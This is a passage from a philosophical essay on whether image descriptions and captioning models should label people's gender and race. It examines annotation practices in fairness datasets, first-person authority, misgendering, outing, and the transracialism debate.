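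Keyes did the coding alone, so the study has no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. This matters more for the immutability result, where another reader might have seen only a careless joke about a wig, than for the binary result, which anyone can check by counting a dataset's labels. Keyes acknowledges that sampling prominent venues may have missed influential papers in specialised ones, but thinks the results are too consistent for this to change the overall picture. The sample ends in 2017, so it provides no direct evidence about the developers of vision-language models.

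A second sample contained 12 human-computer interaction papers that had used such software, mostly to study social networks. None mentioned trans people or described the software's model of gender.

The study shows that researchers almost always used two categories and rarely explained what the categories stood for. Keyes goes further and concludes that no system has ever recognised gender and that all of them merely assign it. Keyes openly states the further premise this requires, that self-knowledge has primacy in defining gender. Byrne would reject that premise. An engineer might accept it and reply that the software was only meant to predict how people look to others, but in that case the researchers should have said so in their papers.

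### Recording what annotators see

More recent datasets often say so. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues at Google relabelled 100,000 pictures from Open Images, a collection of about nine million, for *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021). The original labels for people were "person", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". In most of the collection, annotators drew boxes only around the most specific categories an earlier step had found in the picture. If that step had found "woman" and "person" but missed "man", the men got no box. Schumann and colleagues point out that someone whose gender presentation fitted none of the four specific words could be left out of the data in the same way.

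Schumann and colleagues first had annotators draw a box around every person, which added missing boxes to about 30% of the pictures. The annotators then recorded each person's "perceived gender presentation" as predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine or unknown. Their instructions told them to consider the whole appearance, since someone with short hair may still present as predominantly feminine. Schumann and colleagues included no label for non-binary people because they hold that nobody can label gender identity from an image. Annotators marked 179,612 of the 454,331 boxes, or about 40%, as unknown.

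This removes the pretence that annotators know someone's gender, and it lets them decline to guess. But it still puts everyone who gets a definite label into one of two categories. Annotators were to choose "unknown" when the picture contained too little information, which poorly describes an androgynous-looking person in clear view. The new terms are also hard to match to the old ones. To compare the two sets of labels, Schumann and colleagues counted every "woman" in the original data as "predominantly feminine", though a woman with a buzzcut and a flannel shirt might well present as predominantly masculine.

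*VisoGender* (2023), a dataset that tests how well models match pronouns to people in pictures, also uses perceived gender presentation. The paper explains that the researchers had no contact with those people and could not know their pronouns. A model that writes "her" for someone who uses "him" can therefore be scored as correct if the annotator made the same mistake. That may be acceptable in a study of bias, but it does not test whether the pronoun is correct.

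Schumann and colleagues do not support using their labels to build gender classifiers, because they think the risks outside fairness research outweigh any benefits. A captioning model that used such labels to learn when to write "woman" would be very close to a gender classifier.

### Asking the people in the pictures

The alternative is to ask people their gender. For Meta's Casual Conversations dataset, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, paid 3,011 people in five American cities to appear in videos and state their age and gender. The gender options were male, female, other and N/A, which Hazirbas and colleagues call too simple. Only 0.1%, or about three people, chose "other", too few to calculate a useful error rate. The dataset therefore corrects the standard for women and men but leaves non-binary people almost unmeasured.

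Hazirbas and colleagues then used the self-reported labels to score software for "apparent" gender classification. If a trans man looks like a woman to most people, software that labels him "female" has predicted his apparent gender correctly but is still marked wrong. This is a fair test if the software's users want to know how he identifies, but not if they only want to know how he looks. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) uses self-provided labels from Casual Conversations, perceived labels from Schumann's team, and "apparent" labels from a third collection of 24,108 faces. Anyone comparing results across such datasets has to remember that "gender" does not mean the same thing in all of them.

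Sony asked participants in its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) for their pronouns instead of asking directly about gender. The dataset, described by Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 consenting people from 81 countries and areas. Participants could choose "she", "he", "they" or "ze", more than one of these, "none of the above", or "prefer not to say". Xiang and colleagues reason that people are more likely to share their pronouns publicly, whereas gender identity can be sensitive, especially for minorities.

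Self-reported pronouns are close to an ideal standard for a caption that contains a pronoun, because the person has said which one to use. They work less well as a standard for nouns. Some non-binary people use "she", and a model that calls one of them "a woman" would match the pronoun and still misgender them. Nobody can verify the answers either, and Hutiri and Hoag (2025) say in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that the team took them at face value. That is not a defect if the standard is self-identification, since nobody else is better placed to know, but someone who thinks that "woman" refers to sex would want different evidence.

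Xiang and colleagues do not always keep to pronouns. When they tested two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, CLIP was much more likely to choose a gender-neutral label for people who use "he" (0.69) than for people who use "she" (0.38). They say this reinforces the idea that "male individuals" are the default, and they describe people whose hairstyle led CLIP to the wrong answer as "misgendered". Inferring "male" from "he" is probably harmless for most participants, but the researchers had collected pronouns partly to avoid making that inference.

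Self-reports are also expensive to collect. Sony's team spent nearly $308,500 collecting 28,703 images, of which it kept about a third, plus around $450,000 in fixed costs. Meta's terms rule out training models on the Casual Conversations labels, and Sony's allow training only for detecting or reducing bias. Developers can therefore use self-reported data to show that a captioning model mislabels people, but they need an enormous number of other pictures to teach it to write "woman".

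### Does "a woman" mean "someone who looks like a woman"?

A defender of accuracy can accept all of this and claim only that "woman" can mean that onlookers would take the speaker for a woman. A describer can use the word this way without knowing anybody's sex, identity or social position, and anyone can check the label by showing the photograph to 100 people. If 95 of them say "woman", the label is correct, even if the speaker turns out to be a trans man. It also gives blind readers the same impression that sighted visitors get.

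This is a real check, but its result depends on who the 100 people are. Schumann and colleagues reminded their annotators that norms of gender expression vary between cultures and change over time. Someone also has to decide whether 60 votes out of 100 would be enough. These are ordinary measurement problems, and a researcher could deal with them by reporting how the votes split.

It is much less likely that readers take the caption as a report of such a vote. "The speaker looks like a woman, but he is a man" makes sense, while "The speaker is a woman, but he is a man" sounds like a contradiction or a correction. If "a woman" meant only "someone who looks like a woman", the second sentence would sound as normal as the first. Similarly, if a photograph of Norah Vincent as Ned were captioned "Men at a bowling alley", readers who learned who Ned was would say the caption was wrong about one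 of the people in it, even though it matched what everybody at the bowling alley saw.

Readers of alt text know that the describer is going by appearances, and the defender might answer that this makes alt text a special case. But readers still judge a caption by what the thing actually is. If a caption mentions a wooden table, they can accept that it might be laminate, but once they find out that it is, they conclude that the caption was wrong, even if the table looks wooden. Blind users' caution about automatic descriptions works the same way. They doubt whether the person is really a woman, which makes sense only if they take the caption to say that she is.

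In *Future Genders?*, Haslanger writes that to describe someone by race and gender is "not simply to describe their appearance", but also to place them in a framework of meaning and signal which social norms apply.

This argument rests on ordinary usage, and an experiment could prove it wrong. Researchers could give blind readers the caption, tell them that the speaker is a man whom most viewers take for a woman, and ask whether the caption was true. If most of them said yes, the modest reading would be much more plausible. The union's editor is unlikely to rely on that reading. When the man in the photograph writes to complain, the editor will change "woman" to "man", even though the man's appearance hasn't changed.

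## Can it be wrong to apply a label that is correct?

Suppose the union hands its captions over to a describer that always picks the gender word the speaker in the photograph would have picked. No describer could do this from pictures alone, but imagining one lets us set aside complaints about mistakes. Robin Ellis calls herself a woman, and the caption uses the same word. If she can still reasonably object, more accurate captions would not resolve her objection.

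She might say that the describer had no right to decide her gender, that the caption revealed something she had kept from people, that it made her gender the main thing to notice about her, or that nobody should have inferred her gender from her appearance. Philosophers and critics of gender recognition have developed each of these complaints, and one can apply to a caption even if the others don't.

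### Does a correct guess override anyone's authority?

Keyes considers whether engineers could repair gender recognition by adding trans people to the data. Some have tried, and Keyes accepts that, strictly speaking, they built systems that included trans people. But these systems still settled people's gender for them, and Keyes thinks that no amount of data can change that. The argument is roughly this:

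1. Trans people's genders differ from the ones that others assigned to them. This shows that self-knowledge, rather than assignment by others, comes first in defining gender.
2. Gender recognition software assigns people a gender from outside, without their consent.
3. Therefore no such software can be trans-inclusive, however often its labels are right.

Keyes calls it "a contradiction in terms" for a system to be trans-inclusive while "non-consensually defining someone's gender".

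A program that outputs "woman" for Ellis's photograph may only be predicting what she would answer if asked her gender, which is different from defining it. In that case, her answer still determines whether the label is correct. An engineer could therefore accept the first premise in full and continue to make predictions.

A prediction can turn into an assignment, though, if someone acts on it before the person can answer. A waiter can guess that a regular customer will want tea without ordering for her, but if he brings it without asking, he has ordered for her, even if tea is what she wanted. Several of the uses that worry Keyes are similar, such as proposed systems that alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a toilet, and billboards that advertise cars to men and dresses to women as they walk past. A caption is similar too, because readers hear "a woman" before Ellis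 has had any say.

Even so, a customer who gets the tea she wanted has a fairly mild complaint. Keyes also accepts some inferences about gender. Keyes suggests that, instead of analysing faces, researchers infer gender from what users write about themselves, such as their pronouns, informal terms like "enby" (a non-binary person), or hashtags used by trans communities. The users have not consented to that inference, but the evidence for it is their own words. This suggests that the objection is mainly to guessing from people's bodies and clothes. It would not apply to a caption that took "woman" from Ellis's published biography.

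Talia Bettcher's *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009) argues that trans politics should proceed on the principle that trans people have first-person authority over their own gender. Woollard's *First-Person Authority over Gender* (2026) explains that Bettcher means an ethical authority, in that other people ought to accept someone's statements about their gender as part of respecting them as an autonomous person. According to Rea's *Gender as a Self-Conferred Identity* (2022), someone has ethical first-person authority if it is inappropriate for others to attribute to them a different gender from the one they attribute to themselves. The caption attributes to Ellis the gender she attributes to herself, so it doesn't violate her authority in this sense.

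Dembroff and Wodak (2018), in *He/She/They/Ze*, reach a similar result by distinguishing two duties that campaigners often treat as one: a duty not to deny people's gender identities, and a duty to affirm them. They accept only the first. They point out that nobody thinks it wrong to refer to a woman by her name or job title, though neither affirms her gender. Following Bettcher, they hold that the harm of misgendering comes from placing a person in an opposing category, which a correct label doesn't do.

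Bettcher's account also seems at first to help Keyes. In the trans communities she describes, a speaker who says "I am a woman" is taking on the category, not reporting a fact she has discovered, and nobody else can take it on for her. Woollard concludes that others cannot justifiably believe that someone has a gender the person has not claimed, only that it would make sense for the person to claim it.

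Woollard gives the example of Sam, who came out as a trans woman in 2022 and until then had sincerely said she was a man. In 2020 Sam talks to her friend Anna, a trans woman who recognises her own earlier experiences in what Sam tells her. Anna may think Sam might not be a man, and that "woman" might suit her better. But on Woollard's view, Anna cannot truly believe that Sam is a woman until Sam claims to be one. Software that labelled Sam a woman in 2020 would have done so prematurely, even if the label seemed to have been right once she came out.

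This limits guessing, but only about people who have not yet claimed the gender in question. Woollard counts accepting the gender assigned at birth as claiming it, so nearly all adults have claimed one, including Ellis. First-person authority is also open to dispute. *The Negotiative Theory of Gender Identity and the Limits of First-Person Authority* (2017) objects that some versions of it treat people as unrealistically reliable about themselves. Woollard's version allows that a claim can fail, though she thinks others can hardly ever know that it has.

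A better argument for Keyes's conclusion comes from a case in which the assumptions are true. Dembroff and Wodak imagine a woman with a thick Texan accent whose listeners correctly guess her politics. She may still mind, because the listeners have taken away some of her control over how they interpret her. Gender, race, nationality and profession give onlookers what Dembroff and Wodak call a "blueprint" for interpreting what a person says and does. Ellis may be happy to be a woman and still want the union's website to present her first as an expert on pay.

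Nobody has complete control over how others interpret them, and Dembroff and Wodak grant that others can sometimes change how people are interpreted without wronging them. The Texan's listeners can't help hearing her accent. But the union has a choice, and it could ask Ellis how she would like the caption to read. If it could easily have asked and didn't, she has a reasonable complaint even about a correct caption, though a much smaller one than a man would have if the union had called him a woman. If the union had no way of reaching her, she seems to have no complaint on this ground.

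### What a true label can give away

Dembroff and Wodak describe a graduate student called Asher. He is a man, but most people outside a close group of friends take him for a woman. His new adviser refers to him as "she" in front of the department. Asher can either correct his adviser, which would mean coming out as trans, or let the falsehood stand. Dembroff and Wodak call this dilemma "Disclose or Deceive".

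Asher's adviser has seen him every week but thinks he is a woman and uses the wrong pronoun. Suppose the department puts his photograph on its website with the alt text "A man writes on a whiteboard". The caption is correct, but it outs him to his adviser, so a describer that makes no mistakes could still harm him.

Asher looks like a woman to most people, so a describer who relied on the photograph could not have written that caption. The describer must have learned his gender from another source, such as a friend or a profile on another website. Describers need such sources to correctly label anyone whose gender differs from what onlookers perceive, and some of these people have shared their gender with only a few others. Beyond a certain point, making captions more accurate therefore makes this problem worse.

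The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of Hanley's co-authors, has a theory of privacy called contextual integrity that explains what goes wrong. On this theory, information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which people share it, so dividing facts into secret and public is too crude. Whether a flow is proper depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Asher's friends know that he is a man because he told them in confidence. The caption reveals the same fact to other people, which breaks the terms on which he shared it. The department can't defend itself by pointing out that several people already knew.

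A label can also expose someone other than the person it describes. In another of Dembroff and Wodak's examples, John mentions to colleagues that he and his partner are going to Hawaii, and one of them asks whether "she" is looking forward to the sun. If John replies with the correct pronoun, he tells them that he is gay. A caption that correctly called his partner "a man" would also reveal that John is gay.

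Someone might object that the real problem is discrimination, and that without it neither Asher nor John would have anything to fear. Dembroff and Wodak answer that the harms discrimination causes are worth reducing even while it continues. They also doubt that ending discrimination would completely remove the problem. Even in a tolerant society, it would be presumptuous to ask a stranger, "As a gay man, what do you think about this?", because people have an interest in deciding when such facts become part of a conversation.

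A more serious reply is that most captions reveal nothing new. If a describer uses only the photograph, and the photograph is public, the caption tells blind readers roughly what sighted readers could work out for themselves. This seems right for the union's picture of Ellis, who spoke at a public meeting and makes no secret of being a woman.

The reply needs two qualifications. First, text is easier to search than pictures. A search engine can find every page on which "woman" appears next to a name, without anyone looking at the photographs. Second, Hanley and colleagues observe that readers draw their own conclusions in their heads, whereas a platform's label may be visible to the person it describes. Someone who discovers that Facebook has assigned them a gender, and that others may have read it, can find this stigmatising in a way that a stranger's unspoken guess is not.

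Leaving the word out can also be risky. If the department's website says "a man" or "a woman" under every other photograph and "a person" under Asher's, readers may wonder why. Dembroff and Wodak argue that when most people are called "he" or "she", calling one person "they" suggests that the person is non-binary or has something to conceal. A describer can avoid this by using "person" for everyone, or by asking each person which word to use.

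Exposure is therefore a good and serious objection to some correct labels, since people who are outed can lose their jobs or their safety. But most people are open about their gender with everyone they know, so the objection doesn't apply to them or to Ellis.

### Making gender the thing to notice

An objection that also covered Ellis would have to be about something every gender label does. Dembroff and Wodak offer one as part of their argument against the pronouns "he" and "she". Their moderate claim is that people have a duty not to use "he" or "she" for someone like the rapper Angel Haze, who identifies as neither a man nor a woman. Their radical claim is that people have a duty not to use gender-specific pronouns for anybody.

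Dembroff and Wodak defend the radical claim partly on grounds of fairness. If "he" and "she" remain, a single third pronoun would have to cover every non-binary identity, while men and women each had their own. They compare this with offering gay couples civil unions while reserving marriage for straight ones. Giving each identity its own pronoun instead would make mistakes inevitable, because New York City recognises 31 gender identities and people find even one new pronoun very hard to learn. The perfect describer would not make those mistakes, but the argument about exposure, which they also use, would still apply to it, and so would an argument about emphasis.

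That argument starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that listeners expect speakers to say what is relevant. Saying "She won the Booker Prize twice" about the novelist Hilary Mantel mentions her gender, which suggests that it has something to do with the prize. English speakers use "he" and "she" whatever the topic, which makes gender seem relevant to everything a person does. Dembroff and Wodak argue that this encourages essentialism about gender, the belief that gender is an intrinsic part of people that explains their character and their place in society. Essentialist beliefs are harmful, which is a reason to avoid even a correct "she".

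Dembroff and Wodak imagine a language with one pronoun for thin people, "fee", and another for fat people, "fum". Every sentence about Mantel would have to mention her weight. Most readers will find this appalling, even though the pronouns would be accurate. Dembroff and Wodak challenge defenders of "he" and "she" to explain how those pronouns are different.

They also cite evidence that language affects how people think about gender. Hebrew marks gender far more often than English does, and Finnish hardly marks it at all. Children who grow up speaking Hebrew learn their own gender earlier than children who speak English or Finnish. Other studies have linked frequent use of gender labels around children to stronger stereotypes. In one set of experiments, English speakers were taught the grammatical genders of an invented language called Gumbuzi, and this affected how they did later tasks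 in English.

Dembroff and Wodak admit that the evidence is not conclusive. Turkish has no grammatical gender, yet Turkey is not known for relaxed views about gender. It is also hard, when comparing countries, to separate the effects of a language from everything else about the people who speak it. The experiments are better in this respect, but they tested children, or adults describing objects, rather than adults listening to captions. They make it plausible that a website which mentions gender in every caption could strengthen stereotypes, but they don't show that it would, or by how much.

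One objection to this argument is that it would condemn nearly all ordinary speech. If a correct "she" is objectionable in alt text, it is equally objectionable in everyday conversation, so the objection is not specific to image descriptions. Dembroff and Wodak partly accept this, since their radical claim covers everyone's speech. But they describe their case as presumptive and say that other considerations can outweigh the duty. For example, a paramedic may need to say "she" to make clear which patient to save.

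Dembroff and Wodak also think that abandoning gendered pronouns abruptly could hurt the people it is meant to help. The writer Julia Serano, a trans woman, objects that people use neutral pronouns for trans people but hardly ever for anyone else, which implies that trans women aren't really women. Dembroff and Wodak therefore suggest starting with people who are not vulnerable to this, or with institutions such as journals that can change their practice for everyone. They expect the full change to take a long time. Together with Saguy and Williams, who had made a similar proposal, they replied to critics in *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually*.

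More importantly for captions, the argument in *He/She/They/Ze* covers only pronouns. Speakers can easily avoid the noun "woman", so they can save it for when gender matters. Dembroff and Wodak compare gendered pronouns to a sledgehammer and words like "woman" to the scalpel that speakers need and already have. Their later chapter, *How Much Gender is Too Much Gender?*, extends the case to titles such as "Mrs", endings such as "-ess", and words like "manslaughter" that use "man" for people in general. Even this doesn't rule out calling Ellis a woman. Doing so suggests that her gender is relevant, which is true under a banner about equal pay.

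Their explanation may even fit nouns better than pronouns. English grammar gives most speakers little choice about "she", so listeners can't conclude much from it about what the speaker thinks is relevant. But a describer who writes "a woman" could have written "a speaker", so readers may reasonably infer that the describer thought gender was relevant.

How much they suppose probably depends on what else they have read. "A woman repairs a bicycle" suggests very little if other descriptions on the website are just as likely to say "a man repairs a bicycle", but a good deal more if they call the men "mechanics". A describer could label everyone's gender correctly and still imply, by mentioning it only for women, that a mechanic is normally a man. This would not lower an accuracy score, because every word is true. Emphasis therefore gives Ellis a possible objection to a correct label, but she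 could make it only after seeing where the describer used such labels and where it left them out.

### Can the belief behind a label wrong someone?

A human describer who writes "a woman" usually believes that the person is one. Some philosophers think that a belief can wrong the person it is about, whatever the believer does next. In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) give the example of a man who has struggled with alcohol for years and has been sober for eight months. At a reception, another guest spills wine on his sleeve. He goes home proud of not having had a drink, but his wife smells the wine and concludes that he has started drinking again.

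She has decent evidence, but her belief still hurts him. Basu and Schroeder argue that an apology for not asking first, or for the look on her face, would seem hollow if she went on believing that he had been drinking. They take this as a sign that the belief itself wrongs him, and they think the same is true of many racist and sexist beliefs.

Applied to captions, the argument would be that a describer who looks at Ellis and concludes she is a woman has judged her by her resemblance to other people. That judgment may wrong her even if the evidence is good, and the describer can't undo the wrong by choosing different words afterward. People disagree about whether software has beliefs, so this objection, unlike most complaints about automatic gender recognition, would apply more clearly to the union's editor than to a captioning model.

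Basu and Schroeder discuss two difficulties for the idea that a belief can wrong someone. First, people don't seem to choose their beliefs. Someone who sees rain falling can't help believing that it is raining, and blaming them for that would be like blaming a tornado for its path. Second, it is strange to say that a belief wrongs someone if it meets every proper standard of evidence. A man who misses lunch with a friend because his father is dying has a good justification and owes no apology. If the wife's evidence justifies her belief, perhaps she owes no apology either.

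Their answer to the difficulty about evidence is moral encroachment, the view that how much evidence a belief needs depends partly on how morally bad it would be to get it wrong. Schroeder (2018) makes a comparison in *When Beliefs Wrong* that also helps with the difficulty about control. Someone with a peanut allergy wants better evidence than other people do before concluding that a sandwich contains almond butter. The allergy isn't evidence about what is in the sandwich, but it is a reason to hold off believing, and people have no trouble responding to it. In the same way, the wife may need more evidence than a whiff of wine.

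A simple calculation shows how such harms could set a standard for captions. Let *b* be the benefit of a correct label compared with no label, *c* the harm of a wrong one, and *p* the probability that the label is correct. On average, adding the label does more good than harm only if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently if *p* / (1 − *p*) is greater than *c* / *b*. If a wrong label does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the describer has to be more than 80% sure, and if it does 49 times as much, more than 98% sure. These are roughly the confidence thresholds that Facebook set for ordinary concepts and for the most sensitive ones. The calculation assumes that the system's confidence matches how often it is right. Its reasoning is close to Schroeder's view that worse mistakes require better evidence.

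This is a good reason for caution, but it concerns the risk of being wrong, and Ellis's caption is right. Schroeder holds that beliefs wrong people only when they "falsely diminish" them, so a true belief never wrongs anyone. His example is a human resources manager who suspects a young married applicant of wanting the job for its maternity benefits. If she does, Schroeder says, the manager has not wronged her by believing so. He accepts this conclusion, though he expects it to surprise many readers. The belief that Ellis is a woman is true, and not obviously diminishing, so by his test she has no complaint.

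The manager could still have formed his belief recklessly, just as a driver who runs a red light is reckless even if the road is empty. Critics of Basu and Schroeder think it is enough to criticize how people form such beliefs. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* allows that people may have had a duty to spend more time and attention gathering evidence, but denies that the belief itself wrongs anyone. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner argues that most racist beliefs already fail ordinary standards of evidence, so those standards don't need to be raised for moral reasons.

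*How can beliefs wrong* (2020) calls part of this difficulty the redundancy problem: if morality only rules out beliefs that the evidence already rules out, it adds nothing. Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, accepts that defenders of moral encroachment must show that moral considerations are needed to explain why some beliefs are unjustified. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* offers another defence, that forming a belief closes a question, and closing it too early can wrong someone in a way that merely thinking something likely does not. A describer who thinks the person pictured is probably a woman may still check, but stops checking after concluding that she is. This is a sensible warning to describers, but when the conclusion is true and further checking would only have confirmed it, the person pictured has lost very little.

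Woollard gives a better example, taken from the philosopher Gus Turyn, of a describer who gets the words right and still wrongs someone. Evan believes people who aren't trans when they say what gender they are, but he treats the same statement from a trans person as weak evidence. He meets Fatima, a trans woman, at a party and privately suspends judgement about whether she is a woman. To avoid trouble, he always treats people as the gender they say they are, so she never hears him use the wrong word. Turyn and Woollard both think he wrongs her.

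A museum could do something similar. Its cataloguer might accept most sitters' accounts of themselves but look for corroboration whenever a sitter is trans. Even if the corroboration always turned up and every label was correct, the trans sitters could object that the museum had doubted them when it believed everyone else. Greater accuracy would not remove this objection. We can accept it without deciding whether beliefs in themselves wrong people, because the museum has plainly applied a double standard. But the objection is to the double standard, so a museum that believed all its sitters equally could still label the women "women".

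### Three questions and a wheelchair

These objections are easy to confuse with each other and with complaints about mislabeling. Hanley and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that a describer faces, and warn against treating an answer to one as an answer to the others.

A system is technically accurate if it reliably detects what its developers trained it to detect. Raising the confidence threshold is a response to unreliable detection.

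Whether a label is accurate is a separate question from what the category means and whether it is visible. People dispute what "woman" or "Asian" means, and the meanings shift with time and place. Even if everybody agreed on a definition, a photograph might not show much of what it covers. Facebook appeared to recognise this when it left gender out of its automatic descriptions, on the grounds that gender is more complex and personal than what a photograph shows. It was less consistent about race. A company representative told journalists that the software might mention race if it was confident enough, a condition that addresses accuracy but leaves open what race means and whether a photograph can show it.

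Finally, salience depends on the picture and on the relationship between the blind reader, the person pictured and whoever posted the photograph. For an exhibition, the artist Lior Zalmanson ran famous photographs through Facebook's software, which described President Kennedy being driven through Dallas moments before his assassination as "Ten people, car". The description is accurate but leaves out what makes the picture matter. As for relationships, a reader may want to know much more about a friend's picture than about a stranger's, and a detail that is welcome between friends may be intrusive elsewhere.

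Hanley and colleagues' wheelchair example shows that whether a label is correct and whether to apply it are separate questions. A wheelchair is easy to detect and define, so the tag "wheelchair" avoids the objections to "woman" about accuracy and the nature of the category. It can still be the wrong thing to mention. The wheelchair may be the point of a photograph of a protest about station lifts, but in a photograph of a company's accounts department, the tag may direct readers' attention to one employee's disability for no reason.

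Not everyone who could be labelled wants the label left out. Most of the screen reader users Bennett and colleagues interviewed mentioned any access technology, such as a white cane, when they described pictures of themselves. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised both of the museums Hanley's team studied, says a wheelchair is critical in some contexts and irrelevant in others. He also worries that describers who find disability awkward will leave it out when it matters, which he calls "implicit censorship".

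The wheelchair example shows that a correct and uncontroversial label can still be objectionable, and the same reasoning applies to "woman" even when Ellis has supplied the word herself. Even a label that passes all three tests may still be wrong to publish. Suppose Asher gives a talk to a small group of trans students, and the organisers want to post a photograph of it on the university's website. He has told them he is a trans man, so the label is accurate, comes from him and is highly relevant to the picture. They should still ask him before they put it in the alt text, because his adviser reads the website and may not know he is trans.

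## Does the objection hold for race as it does for gender?

The union's editor called Robin Ellis "a Black woman", and several of the objections to "woman" apply to "Black" with little change. The editor inferred Ellis's race from a photograph. If Ellis's colleagues thought she was white, the caption could expose something she had kept from them. But much of the case against classifying people by gender relied on the idea that people are the authorities on their own gender, and far fewer people believe that about race.

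### What "Black" might refer to

Some philosophers think the word "race" refers to nothing real. Kwame Anthony Appiah argued in *The Uncompleted Argument* (1985) that there are no races, because nothing in biology fits the concept of race as people use it. Naomi Zack reached a similar conclusion in *Race and Mixed Race* (1993). On this view, "Black" is like "witch" in a seventeenth-century court record. The whole village may have agreed about who the witches were, but they were all mistaken. If these philosophers are right, a describer could never get a racial label right, however clear the photograph. But the describer could still report that Ellis calls herself Black. Appiah himself later wrote about racial identities, which people acquire because others label them and they come to think of themselves in the same terms.

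Haslanger thinks races are real but social. On her account, a race is roughly a group that a society subordinates or privileges because of bodily features that people take as signs of ancestry in a particular part of the world. Photographs are fairly good evidence of race in this sense, since how people are treated depends largely on how they look. But it also depends on where they are. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, note that someone who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil. The same caption could therefore give blind readers in Chicago and São Paulo different ideas of whom it describes.

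Michael Hardimon defends a more modest concept in *Rethinking Race* (2017). A race in his minimal sense is a group of people who share a pattern of visible features, a common ancestry and an origin in a particular region. It implies nothing about anyone's character, ability or rank. This concept suits describers better because visible features are part of the definition, but they are only part of it. Dark brown skin and tightly curled hair are common in both Papua New Guinea and West Africa, and a photograph of Ellis does not show where her ancestors lived.

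If Appiah and Zack are right, racial labels cannot be made more accurate, and the objection to them is as strong as it could be. On the other two accounts, the describer is inferring a person's race, and the inference may be well supported. Ellis does not become Black by saying that she is on any of the three accounts.

### Rachel Dolezal and the argument from self-identification

Rachel Dolezal led the Spokane, Washington, branch of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, until June 2015, when she resigned after the public learned that her parents are white. She had presented herself as a Black woman for some years. Someone describing a 2014 photograph of her might well have written "a Black woman". That would have matched both how she presented herself and how she said she identified, yet most people would now call it false. Many of them would call "a woman" a correct description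 of a trans woman who presents herself and identifies as a woman.

Tuvel (2017, *In Defense of Transracialism*) argues that the considerations in favour of accepting trans people's decisions also favour accepting a sincere decision to change race. She starts from the principle that it is generally wrong to stop people from taking on the identity they want. For example, someone who feels she belongs in the Jewish community should be able to take conversion classes, though a rabbi may turn her away if she isn't serious. Tuvel leaves open whether Dolezal was sincere. The article caused such a dispute that the journal's associate editors apologised for publishing it, according to *Philosopher's Article On Transracialism Sparks Controversy*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

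The obvious difference is that people can change their bodies but not their ancestry. Tuvel replies that ancestry determines race only in societies that have made it the deciding factor. She argues that racial groups are genetically arbitrary because there is more genetic variation within them than between them. The philosopher Charles Mills lists five things that generally help to decide someone's race: their own awareness of their ancestry, the public's awareness of it, culture, experience and self-identification. Societies weigh these differently, and Tuvel suggests that Dolezal might count as Black in a place such as Brazil, where ancestry matters less. She also quotes Michael Root, who imagines a procedure for becoming a "naturalized" member of another race, as immigrants become citizens.

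The genetic point is weaker than it seems, because Dolezal's parents are white however much people vary within racial groups, and a definition like Hardimon's uses ancestry directly. Tuvel can answer that choosing such a definition is a social decision. Mills agrees that ancestry is crucial only because people take it to be, but no individual can opt out of that shared understanding. Cressida Heyes goes further, arguing that beliefs about the nature of race limit what anyone can become, and that Americans understand race as a matter of ancestry as well as of the body. Tuvel objects that, by the same reasoning, a trans person born into a society that did not recognise trans people would have to give up her gender.

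That is a good answer to the question of how a society ought to sort people, but the union's editor only needs to know what readers today will understand by "Black". Most will take it to imply something about ancestry, so calling Dolezal Black would mislead them. Hardly anyone uses "Black" for a person with no Black ancestors, whereas usage of "woman" is divided. This may be an accident of history, but describers have to use words their readers will understand.

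In *Why We Shouldn't Compare Transracial to Transgender Identity*, Dembroff and Payton (2020) offer a reason beyond usage. They argue that racial inequality mainly accumulates across generations and gender inequality does not. If a bank refused a Black couple a mortgage in 1950, their grandchildren may have inherited less as a result. But most families include both women and men, so sisters and brothers usually share whatever their parents leave. Dembroff and Payton conclude that transracial identification undermines a society's reckoning with racial injustice.

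This helps explain why people care who claims to be Black, but it doesn't quite match how they use the word. A woman who moved from Ghana to Chicago last year inherited none of the losses caused by American segregation, yet Americans will call her Black. A white child adopted by a Black family may grow up with less because of what that family lost, but Americans will still call the child white.

Philosophers still disagree about whether any reply to Tuvel succeeds. Sealey (2018), in *Transracialism and White Allyship*, argues that three main objections to transracial identity still hold despite Tuvel's answers. Dyer (2026) tests the premises of Sealey's reply and of Dembroff and Payton's for consistency, and defends the analogy between race and gender.

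Neither Tuvel's view of race nor her critics' would justify classifying people by sight. Tuvel argues that race can depend on self-identification, which a photograph doesn't show, while her critics argue that it depends partly on ancestry, which a photograph shows only indirectly. In a 2021 post on the Blog of the APA, Tuvel discusses Ronnie Gladden, an academic who looks like a Black man and identifies as a white woman. A describer with only a photograph would probably write "a Black man". If Gladden asked for a correction, many people would change "man" but keep "Black".

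Ellis's own account of her race still deserves priority, though for a different reason. She knows who her parents are and how strangers treat her, so she is the best witness even if her word doesn't settle the matter. The argument from self-identification carries over best to people whose ancestry leaves several answers open, because they have something closer to authority over which answer to use. A woman with one Black parent and one white parent may call herself Black, mixed or both. If she says "mixed" and the describer writes "Black", the describer has overruled a choice that most people would think was hers.

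Social scientists already separate these meanings of "race". Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish the race people say they are, the race they tick on a form, the race others take them for, and the race they think others take them for. These can differ for one person, and some people's self-identification has not matched their medical records or death certificates. Researchers who study voting may need to know how people identify, while those who study racial profiling need to know what race the police take them for. A describer working from a photograph can only report what race someone appears to be, but readers can't tell from the word "Black" that it refers only to appearance.

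### Courts and censuses that kept changing the categories

Critics object to where the current standards for racial labels came from, even if a describer applies them correctly. Governments have also classified people by sex and given women fewer rights than men. Race stands out because officials so often redrew the categories while people's rights depended on them.

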